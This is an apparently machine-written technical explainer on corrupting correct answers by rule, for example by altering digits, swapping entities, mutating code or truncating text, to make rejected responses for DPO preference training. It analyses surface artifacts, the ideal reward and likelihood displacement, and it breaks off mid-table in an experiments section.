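# Corrupting correct answers by rule to make rejected responses for preference training

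## What rule-made rejected responses are

Preference training is a stage of building a language model in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better answer, called the *chosen response*, relative to the worse one, called the *rejected response*. Correct answers to use as chosen responses are often available, since many mathematics and programming datasets include worked solutions. An easy way to make a rejected response is to corrupt a copy of the correct answer with a short program that changes its numbers, swaps a name, flips a comparison in a piece of code or cuts off the ending.

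In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built such pairs from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with step-by-step solutions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The chosen first step is "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May," and the rejected one is "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May." The rule replaces each digit with one drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 and leaves every other character unchanged. If the result matches the original, the program draws again. A step without digits yields no pair.

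### How a model learns from a pair

One form of preference training has two stages. First, a *reward model* learns to give better answers higher scores. Then, during reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and shifts towards those that score well. Most reward models score an answer as a whole, but what *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls a *process reward model* scores each reasoning step separately.

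Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

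- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected response ("l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the same model from just before preference training.
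- $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Lahlou and colleagues used 0.2.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio increases relative to the rejected response's.

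The formula comes from the two-stage method, which commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The reward model learns $r$ by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model with the highest reward, less a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference. The optimal model is $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]+\beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z(x)$ term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. Substituting that difference into the reward model's loss gives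 the DPO loss, in which the language model's own log-ratio replaces the reward.

The formula does not depend on where $y_l$ came from, so the calculation is the same whether a person ranked it below another answer or a script generated it.

### Where rejected responses come from

In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. On tasks with a right answer, the rejected response from such a procedure is typically a *sampled negative*, a wrong answer that a model produced while trying to solve the task. Its mistake is a *natural error*, one that a model or a person makes without being told to.

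A *rule-made negative* is a rejected response made by applying a fixed, programmatic edit to a correct answer. The edit procedure is called the *corruption rule*.

Rule-made errors differ from errors that a model writes on request. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) took 130,000 of their best synthetic clinical examples and prompted GPT-4o, as an "error inducer", to write marginally wrong outputs to serve as rejected responses. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) asked models to alter text at six levels of severity, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination, to test automatic measures of text quality. A prompted model can pick a plausible mistake and rewrite the neighbouring words to fit, but nobody knows in advance exactly what it will change. A corruption rule makes the same kind of edit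 every time, and the program can log where, but the resulting mistake may be one that nobody would make.

A "wrong" answer sampled from a model may be right, a problem that rules largely avoid. Lahlou and colleagues also had a weaker model, Llama-2-7B-chat, write a first step for the Natalia problem. It wrote that she sold 48 clips in April and half as many, 24, in May. This step is correct, but the pair still lists it as the rejected response. Lahlou and colleagues considered such cases likely enough that they also applied the digit rule to the weaker models' answers.

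### The main corruption rules

Rules differ in what they damage, and so in what a model might learn from the result.

| Rule | Correct answer → damaged answer | Intended lesson | How to check that the result is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | "48/2 = 24 clips" → "32/4 = 19 clips" | Carry quantities over from the question and calculate correctly | Redo the arithmetic and compare the quantities with those in the question |
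| Swapped entities | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" → "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Attach facts to the right name | Look the claim up, and make sure the new name is not also right |
| Altered steps | "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72" → "Half of 48 is 24, and 48 − 24 = 24" | Make each step follow from the ones before | Follow the solution through and see whether the step or the final answer is now false |
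| Code edits | `i < n` → `i > n` in a loop condition | Write programs that behave as the task requires | Run the program's tests |
| Shuffling | "Boil the water. Add the pasta. Drain it." → "Drain it. Boil the water. Add the pasta." | Put things in an order that makes sense | Confirm that the order mattered, since a list of unrelated items survives shuffling |
| Truncation | "She sold 24 in May, so 72 altogether." → "She sold 24 in May, so" | Finish the answer | Confirm that the missing part held something the question called for |
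| Instruction violations | Three bullet points → four bullet points, where the prompt asked for exactly three | Obey explicit constraints | Count the bullet points with a script |

The names in the left-hand column describe the damage but don't specify who or what causes it. A program can swap one legal citation for another using a list of article numbers, but inventing a believable regulation takes a person or a language model. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of damage in answers to questions about European financial regulation. Its operations replace a cited article with another from the same law, cite a version of a provision that was not in force, or insert a made-up threshold or decision. The researchers chose each type because they had seen models make that mistake.

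An edit can also leave the answer correct. Lahlou and colleagues check only that the corrupted step differs from the original, so "5 + 3 = 8" could become "3 + 5 = 8" and count as wrong, though that swap happens only once in a thousand draws. The risk is larger in code, and software testers have terms for it. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change made by rule. A *killed mutant* fails at least one test, and an *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original. For example, if a loop counts up one at a time from zero to a positive `n`, changing its condition from `i < n` to `i != n` usually makes no difference. A mutant that passes every test may be equivalent, or the tests may be too weak to expose it.

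Prose has no test suite, so people or models have to judge whether a corrupted response is worse. The annotation guide in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) covers reversed causes, missing details, swapped entities and inverted logic. Annotators decide whether a user who saw only the corrupted response would get wrong information or a bad outcome, and they can answer "borderline". Rakhmasari and colleagues use three judge models and keep a pair only if the judges score the correct answer higher than the corrupted one by a set margin. This protects the labels but discards errors too subtle for the judges to detect, which are arguably the ones a model most needs to learn about.

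### The attraction and the worry

People like corruption rules first because they are inexpensive. Lahlou and colleagues stress that they improved results on mathematics problems without extra annotation or outside data. The 7,473 training problems in GSM8K contain 34,197 solution steps, and the digit rule can turn each step that has digits into as many wrong versions as needed.

The label also requires no human annotation. Eigler and colleagues make this argument for model-written damage. Human judgements are expensive, exist mostly for English and go out of date as systems improve, but when the damage is deliberate, the quality ranking follows from how the data was made. The argument is stronger for a fixed rule, because the program also determines where the error is. That location is valuable for training a process reward model, which needs labels for individual steps and not just for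 the answer.

Corruption rules can leave *surface artifacts*, which are features that mark an answer as rejected without being what makes it wrong. When the digit rule changes a two-digit number, the new number has a one-in-ten chance of starting with a zero, as in "07 clips". Worked solutions rarely contain such numbers, so a model could lower its loss on those pairs by learning to avoid leading zeros, without learning any arithmetic. Truncated answers are shorter and often lack a final full stop, and shuffled answers may open with "therefore".

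A related complaint is that rules may produce mistakes the model would never make. Rakhmasari and colleagues argue that DPO teaches little when the model never produces the rejected answer. Lahlou and colleagues similarly say that a random string of tokens would be invalid but useless as a rejected response. Their ideal is a step that is almost correct, or one with an error that a person or a model could be expected to make.

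Large edits can leave an obvious trace, but very small ones may provide too little training signal. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports experiments on extracting the statements on which two accounts of the same events agree or conflict. After DPO, three of the four models did worse at finding conflicts than they had with the best prompt alone. For Qwen-3-8B, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious extractions, fell from 22.72 to 18.62. The paper's tentative explanation is that a chosen and a rejected response may differ in only a few extracted items, which gives a weak signal about local mistakes.

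### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers were learning from damaged text well before preference training. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, wanted a program to work out parts of speech from unlabelled sentences. They surrounded each sentence $x_i$ with a "neighbourhood" $N(x_i)$, made up of the sentence itself and slightly altered copies, and maximised

$$\prod_i p\left(X_i = x_i \mid X_i \in N(x_i), \theta\right)$$

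This is the probability that the real sentence occurs, given that some sentence in the neighbourhood does. They did not claim that every altered copy was bad. Their example was the sentence "Natural language is a delicate thing". Deleting one of its six words at random makes it ungrammatical only two times in three, while swapping any two neighbouring words always spoils it.

The choice of rule strongly affected accuracy. With 96,000 words of training text, the version that swapped neighbouring words tagged 74.7% of ambiguous words correctly. The version that deleted single words tagged 59.9% correctly, slightly below the 60.9% for expectation-maximization, the standard method of the time, which used no altered sentences. Smith and Eisner explained that deleting a word often does little damage to a sentence, and that a model can learn to favour the full sentence over the shortened ones without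 using the familiar parts of speech. This is close to today's worry about artifacts, because the model learned to distinguish original sentences from altered ones in a way that didn't help it tag words.

Okanohara and Tsujii (2007), in *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, sampled their incorrect sentences from a simple statistical model of word sequences, so their method is a precursor of sampling rejected responses more than of editing correct ones. To check the labels, they showed a native English speaker a mixture of real and generated sentences. The speaker marked all the real ones as correct and all but one of the generated ones as incorrect. A linear classifier that saw only three-word sequences reached 51.28% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and a more flexible one reached 73.65%, which suggests that no very simple feature distinguished the generated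 sentences. Okanohara and Tsujii acknowledged that their classifier might miss kinds of incorrect sentences that their generator did not produce. They did not think this serious because the statistical model could filter those sentences out, a safeguard that is missing when someone trains a model on corrupted answers.

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, credited that work for the real-or-fake setup but returned to making fakes by editing real text. They took short windows of text from Wikipedia, replaced the middle word with a random one, and trained a network $f$ with the loss $\max(0,\,1-f(s)+f(s^w))$, where $s$ is the real window and $s^w$ the altered one. The loss reaches zero once the real window scores at least 1 higher than the fake. A rule makes the rejected window in each pair, and the loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap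 between the two. But they wanted numerical representations of words that would be useful for other tasks, and did not need the network to avoid writing bad sentences.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, fitted a statistical model by using logistic regression to distinguish real data from artificial noise. They proved that the estimates converge on the right parameters as the data grow. The proof applies to a model of the data's own distribution, and does not show that a language model that can tell correct answers from edited ones will also avoid errors the editing rule never introduces.

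### The kinds of evidence

Theory can only partly establish whether models trained on rule-made negatives learn to avoid real errors. We can work out from the loss function what a model could learn from a given set of pairs, including whether a surface artifact alone would be enough to lower the loss, but not which of these things a particular model will learn.

Training experiments compare a model's performance before and after training on the pairs. They can show that the method helps, but on their own they can't show why. The model also gets more training on the chosen responses, so a gain may have little to do with the particular errors in the rejected ones.

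A *partial-input test* withholds information that the task requires, such as the question, and checks whether a classifier can still tell chosen responses from rejected ones. A classifier could do this for the Natalia pair, since 32/4 is not 19 regardless of the question. A high score proves that the data contains a shortcut, but not that the trained model relies on it.

A *transfer test* trains a model on inserted errors and measures its performance on natural ones. It comes closest to the practical question, but a failure may mean that the model relied on artifacts or that it learned about a real type of error that models seldom make.

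Researchers can help separate those explanations by changing the rule. If they remove one trace, for example by banning leading zeros, and retrain on otherwise similar pairs, a drop in performance suggests that the earlier gain depended on that trace. If performance doesn't drop, they can rule out that trace but not others they haven't thought of.

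## What a preference loss can learn from corrupted answers

A preference loss falls whenever the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, so a model can learn from anything that reliably distinguishes the two responses. When the rejected responses are made by rule, we know exactly how they were produced and can calculate which reward would fit the data best.

### The ideal reward

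The following derivation is worked out here, not taken from a published source. Take a single prompt. Correct answers to it appear in the dataset with probability $p(y)$, and the corruption rule turns answer $a$ into answer $b$ with probability $c(b\mid a)$. A pair with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected therefore turns up with probability $p(a)\,c(b\mid a)$, and the same two answers turn up the other way round with probability $p(b)\,c(a\mid b)$. Among all pairs made of these two answers, $a$ is the chosen one in a share

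$$q=\frac{p(a)\,c(b\mid a)}{p(a)\,c(b\mid a)+p(b)\,c(a\mid b)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share as $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, and the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the real share. Solving for the difference in reward gives

$$r(a)-r(b)=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}}_{\text{plausibility}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{c(b\mid a)}{c(a\mid b)}}_{\text{trace of the rule}}$$

In DPO the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $s_\theta$, so the same formula gives $\beta$ times the best gap between the two log-ratios.

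The plausibility term compares how likely each answer is to appear among correct answers. If $b$ is wrong and the dataset contains no mistakes, $p(b)$ is zero and the ideal gap is infinite. But the term also depends on how often people write each correct answer. If "5 + 3 = 8" is three times as common in worked solutions as "3 + 5 = 8", its reward is $\log 3$ higher, although both are right.

The trace term compares how easily the rule turns $a$ into $b$ with how easily it turns $b$ into $a$. It does not depend on whether either answer is correct.

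The nearest published precedent is Ceylan and Gutmann's *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (2018). They fitted statistical models by training them to tell real data points from randomly altered copies, and their optimum is the same sum of two logarithms. But they knew the probability of each alteration and wrote the trace term into the loss, so the model had to learn only $\log p$. The DPO loss has no such correction, so any trace the rule leaves becomes part of the reward. Someone who can calculate $c$ in both directions could add the correction to DPO, provided that neither probability is zero.

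### Symmetric and one-way rules

Uniform digit replacement is symmetric. In a step with $k$ digits, the rule picks each of the $10^k-1$ other digit strings with equal probability, so it is as likely to change the corrupted step into the original as the original into the corrupted step. The ratio $c(b\mid a)/c(a\mid b)$ is therefore 1, and the trace term is zero. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) contains the same simplification for symmetric alterations in general.

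A symmetric rule can still leave surface artifacts such as leading zeros, which enter through the plausibility term because they are rare in correct answers.

A rule that inserts an endless loop into a program, such as `while True: pass`, never removes one, so $c(a\mid b)$ is zero and the trace term is infinite. Truncation is also one-way, since it never lengthens a text. Ceylan and Gutmann's theorem does not cover these cases because it requires $c(a\mid b)$ to be above zero.

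With the endless loop, the trace is also the error, so the model learns something true but narrow. It can lower the loss by avoiding that one construction without learning anything about loops that stop one step too early. A script that strips out comments while inserting a bug would be worse. Missing comments would then distinguish every corrupted copy from its commented original, even though they don't make a program wrong.

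Some traces can't be expressed as a reward. A reward gives each answer a single score, so the gaps between scores around a closed loop of answers must add up to zero. The plausibility term always satisfies this condition, but the trace term may not. Suppose correct answers use "so", "thus" and "hence" equally often. A rule replaces "so" with "thus", "thus" with "hence" and "hence" with "so" 90% of the time, and makes the reverse replacements 10% of the time. The ideal gap at each of the three steps is $\log 9$, about 2.2, so the three add up to 6.6 instead of zero. A person who knew the rule could identify the original word in nine pairs out of ten. But the best-fitting scores for the three words are equal, so a model trained on these pairs would learn no preference among them.

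*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that scores can reproduce the preferences in a dataset if and only if the odds that a pair appears with $a$ preferred to $b$, rather than $b$ to $a$, equal $h(a)/h(b)$ for some positive function $h$. Otherwise, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real preferences, averaged over the pairs in the data.

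They also prove that the condition always holds when the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, with probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$. The ideal reward is then $\log[p_+(y)/p_-(y)]$. Sampled negatives fit this description if the model writes them without seeing the reference answer, but rule-made negatives don't, because each is an edited copy of the chosen response. Independence doesn't remove artifacts, though. If people wrote the chosen responses and a model wrote the rejected ones, $p_+/p_-$ includes every difference between human and machine style.

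### One reference answer per problem

The formula assumes that we could see each pair of answers many times in both orders. Datasets such as GSM8K usually supply one worked solution per problem, so each pair appears in only one order. Any scoring method that ranks every original above its corrupted copy can then bring the loss as close to zero as we like by making its scores larger. If checking the arithmetic and spotting the trace both rank all the pairs correctly, the loss doesn't favor either method. Which one the model learns depends on its biases, including which features it already represents strongly and which are easiest to change.

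The first training step gives some idea of what the model learns. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which an answer's log-ratio is a weighted sum of its features. Each pair moves the weights in the direction of the feature difference between its two answers, and every pair has the same influence at first, so the first step follows the average difference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) cites a similar finding by Moya and colleagues, that from the first gradient step a model starts to learn any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses, even one unrelated to content.

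Yamamoto and Kawahara ran into this problem with sampled negatives. They wanted a model to recall facts from documents it had been trained on, and used reference answers as chosen responses and the model's own answers as rejected ones. About two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference on the facts and differed only in things like length and wording. Standard DPO did not improve accuracy. They then had a judge model find the pairs with no factual difference, swapped chosen and rejected in those pairs, and weighted them so that the style signals cancel. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, for example, the weight is 2/3, so the total style signal is $2-3\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0$ while the factual signal remains. This version improved accuracy. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes the style difference is the same in every pair.

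Something similar might work for corruption rules. An equivalent mutant is a program that the rule has edited without changing its behavior, so it has the rule's trace without the error. Dataset builders would normally discard such programs, but including a few pairs with the mutant as the chosen response would weaken the link between the trace and the "rejected" label.

### A worked example with digits

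Suppose a question requires adding 17 and 25, and the correct step is "17+25=42". The step has six digits, so the digit rule has 999,999 possible results. Counting them shows how often each clue reveals that the step was corrupted.

| Clue | Share of corrupted steps | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A number being added differs from the one in the question | 99.99% | Compare the step with the question |
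| The equation is false | 99.5% | Add two two-digit numbers |
| The last digit of the result is wrong for the numbers shown | 90% | Add two one-digit numbers |
| The result is smaller than one of the numbers being added | 66% | Compare sizes |
| A number starts with zero | 27% | Look at the first digit of each number |

All four digits of 17 and 25 stay the same in only about one in 10,000 draws, so at least one changes 99.99% of the time. Each of the three numbers has a 90% chance of not starting with zero, so the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. There are 10,000 ways to fill in the two numbers being added, and 5,050 of them have a sum below 100. Each of those has one correct result, so 5,050 of the million possible fillings, or about 0.5%, are true equations.

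Nearly all of those true equations are still wrong answers. For example, "31+48=79" is correct arithmetic but unrelated to the question. The only corrupted version that would be an acceptable answer is "25+17=42".

The clue that covers the most cases is whether the step uses the numbers in the prompt, which in the setup of Lahlou and colleagues contains the question and any earlier steps. A model can separate almost every pair by checking this, without doing any arithmetic. The wrong numbers are part of what makes the step wrong, so this clue is not a surface artifact, and copying quantities correctly is a real skill. But the phrase "training on wrong arithmetic" suggests a different skill. Leading zeros are an artifact, though a fairly weak one. A classifier that looked only for them and otherwise guessed would pick the correct step in about 64% of pairs.

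The rule rarely produces mistakes that would teach a model to calculate. A pupil who forgets to carry writes "17+25=32", but the rule produces that error only about once in a million draws. About once in 10,000 draws, it keeps both 17 and 25 and changes only the result. If all 34,197 solution steps in GSM8K looked like this one, a dataset with one corrupted version of each would contain three or four such cases. Shorter sums keep their operands more often, and "5+3=8" keeps its 5 and its 3 in about 1% of corrupted versions. If the rule changed only the result, the model could no longer spot a rejected answer by comparing its operands with the question, and the remaining clues would mainly depend on arithmetic.

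### Easy pairs lose their influence

A clue that separates most pairs also affects how much a model can learn from the others. For a single pair, the DPO update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the reward gap, $\beta[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)]$. The bracket raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m)$ sets how strongly. It starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.12 when the gap reaches 2 and to 0.007 when it reaches 5.

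A model that has learned to avoid leading zeros therefore learns little more from the 27% of pairs that contain them, while the other 73% keep training it to use other clues. If one clue appears in every pair, the whole dataset loses its influence once the model has learned that clue. In the digit example, comparing the answer with the question reveals a clue in nearly every pair. Once a model does this reliably, the data may do little to teach it to check sums.

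Ceylan and Gutmann tested a model on data that lay near a ring in five dimensions. Standard noise samples mostly fell inside the ring, where real data are rare, so they were easy to tell from real data and the model learned little from them. Noise made by altering real data points stayed near the ring and cut the estimation error by about a factor of ten. They also warn that alterations that are too small make the gradients small. This suggests that corruption rules should make edits that are neither obvious nor trivial, much like the "almost correct" steps that Lahlou and colleagues had in mind.

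A pair's influence on training fades slowly relative to the change in probabilities. With $\beta=0.2$, the weight halves only after the chosen response has become about 243 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. A reward gap of 5 corresponds to a factor of about 70 billion. Spread over six digits, that is only a factor of 65 per digit, so an easy pair may well reach it, but training keeps lowering the rejected response's probability long after the model has in effect stopped producing it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that process images as well as text. When the rejected response is easy to tell apart, the weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress its gradient, which stays large and noisy although the loss is small.

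### How the correct answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose that training changes these to 0.2 and 0.001. With $\beta=0.2$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.38, even though the chosen response is half as likely as before and the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. They point out that a model can minimise the loss by reducing the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one.

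Ordinary preference training often lowers the probability of chosen responses, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell on test data after DPO.

Rule-made negatives may be especially prone to it because they are so similar to the chosen responses. Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, noticed that DPO lowered the probability of chosen responses when the two answers in each pair differed by only a few edits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out why. For a small step, the change in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to

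$$g_w\cdot g_w-g_w\cdot g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The expression is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. Lowering the rejected response then drags the chosen one down with it.

They then followed this token by token, a token being a word or part of a word, for two answers that differ in a single token in the middle:

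- Before the edit, the two answers are identical and the pushes cancel.
- At the edit, the correct token becomes more likely.
- After the edit, the tokens of the chosen response become less likely, although both answers continue with the same words.

The fall after the edit follows from an assumption, also made by Pal and colleagues, that the shared ending is more predictable to the model after a correct beginning than after a corrupted one. Suppose the model gives the word "clips" a probability of 0.95 after "48/2 = 24" and 0.80 after "48/2 = 19". The push on a word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the downward push is four times the upward push (0.20 against 0.05). Each push also changes the word's probability in similar contexts, so the net effect is to make "clips" less likely after the correct beginning too. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending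 is longer.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, with tweets labelled as positive or negative. They made the rejected responses by flipping the label, which is in effect corruption by rule. The chosen response became more likely when the answer was a single word. It became less likely when "sentiment" followed the label, and its likelihood fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" followed. The model was small and the task simple, but the likelihood changed in the predicted direction in each case.

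Preference training can make the chosen answer less likely even when both answers are single words. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one word to favour and one to avoid. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Yuan and colleagues had proved that single-token pairs avoid this problem when only the model's last layer can change. Razin and colleagues' theory lets the internal representations change too, so the outcome depends on how the model represents the two words and on which other words lie in the direction from the rejected word to the chosen one.

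For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers in which it represents the text so far. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the ranking, and the ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly. Edit distance, the measure Pal and colleagues suggested, did not predict displacement.

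That result weakens the general claim that similar wording causes displacement, but it doesn't rule out displacement from rule-made negatives. The pairs came from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, ordinary preference datasets that probably contain few close copies. For a lightly edited copy, $H_l$ is close to $H_w$ and the score is near zero. Embeddings of different responses usually have a positive inner product, so adding text to the rejected response tends to raise the score and deleting text tends to lower it. By this reasoning, rules that insert text should cause more displacement than rules that delete it.

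### Where the probability goes

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which most of that probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and we take one large gradient step, of size 1, directly on the words' scores to make the third word less likely. The new probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second word has lost more probability than the word we were trying to suppress, and the first has gained what both lost.

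Squeezing is strongest when the rejected word was already unlikely. Rule-made negatives are therefore especially prone to it, since a model would seldom write "32/4 = 19" unprompted. DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, and in the simple model this cancels the squeezing at the first token where the two answers differ. The cancellation can fail at later tokens, because the text before them differs between the two answers.

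Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary preference data. In the run they describe in most detail, nearly every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen one. But the log-probability of the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and finds that an optimiser designed to avoid sharply curved regions reduces the effect.

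Squeezing makes a model worse when its most probable answer is wrong. When the model usually solves a problem correctly, putting more probability on its most probable answer may even raise its test score. This offers another explanation for improvements from DPO on corrupted answers, since training might only make the model more likely to give correct answers it already favoured. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to harm mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. Displaced probability is therefore likely to land on a wrong one. Harm is not inevitable, though, as Lahlou and colleagues found gains on mathematics problems.

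The harm can be severe in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate rose.

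Longer training tends to make displacement worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the same model to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch and 34.7% after four. With SquaredPO, an alternative loss that strengthens the regularisation on a chosen response as its probability falls, the rate was still 51.0% after four epochs.

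Several other remedies change the loss or the training data:

- **A penalty on falling chosen responses.** Pal and colleagues add a penalty whenever the chosen response drops below its reference probability. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty becomes substantial only when that probability is close to zero, and that a model can still minimise the loss by eliminating the rejected response.
- **Imitation of the chosen response.** Others add the ordinary loss for copying the chosen response. With common settings, Cho and colleagues calculate, this pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO part does. An improvement may then owe little to the rejected responses.
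- **A limit on the rejected response's influence.** Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference values, so that driving it to zero brings only a limited reward. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step.
- **Control of outlier tokens.** *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few tokens with sharp drops account for a significant part of displacement, and reduces it with an added regularisation term.
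- **Practice on rejected responses first.** Ren and Sutherland fine-tune the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer so unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the usual version's 69% of the time. They note that both responses are often reasonably good. Corrupted answers are not, and this remedy would mean teaching the model to write false equations before teaching it not to.

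### Predictions

The theory leaves open which clues a real model uses, but it does say what to look for in each case.

- **Digits.** If models rely on comparison with the question, training on fully corrupted steps should reduce copying mistakes more than calculation mistakes. A rule that changes only the result should do more for calculation.
- **Missing questions.** A classifier that doesn't see the question should still detect most corrupted steps if it can add, and should do only modestly better than chance if it relies on leading zeros.
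- **One-way rules.** Models should separate these pairs early in training, after which the loss has little left to teach. Any improvement on natural errors should be limited to errors that resemble the inserted one.
- **Swapped roles.** If every answer serves as the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, a model can't tell them apart from the answer alone. Improvements that survive this arrangement must depend on the prompt.
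- **Position and length of the edit.** Chosen responses should lose more probability when a long shared text follows the edit, and more when the rule inserts text than when it deletes some. Researchers can check this only if they record the probabilities of both responses and not just the gap.
- **Nonsense errors.** If improvements come mainly from greater confidence in answers the model already favoured, absurd corruptions should work about as well as realistic ones. If realistic errors work better under otherwise equal conditions, the content of the errors matters.

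## Training experiments with altered numbers and reasoning steps

The digit rule edits a step without regard to its meaning. Lahlou and colleagues tested whether training on its output still helps. They first used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, on Falcon2-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Each of the 34,197 solution steps in GSM8K's training problems supplied one example. The prompt contained the question and any earlier steps, and the model learned to write the next step.

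They then ran DPO on the same prompts for one pass. The chosen response was the correct next step, and the rejected response was a copy with random digits. They tested the model on unseen GSM8K problems, on AQuA (algebra questions with five answer options) and on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They also repeated the procedure with AQuA's training problems instead of GSM8K's.

| Falcon2-11B | GSM8K (1,319 questions) | AQuA (254) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) |
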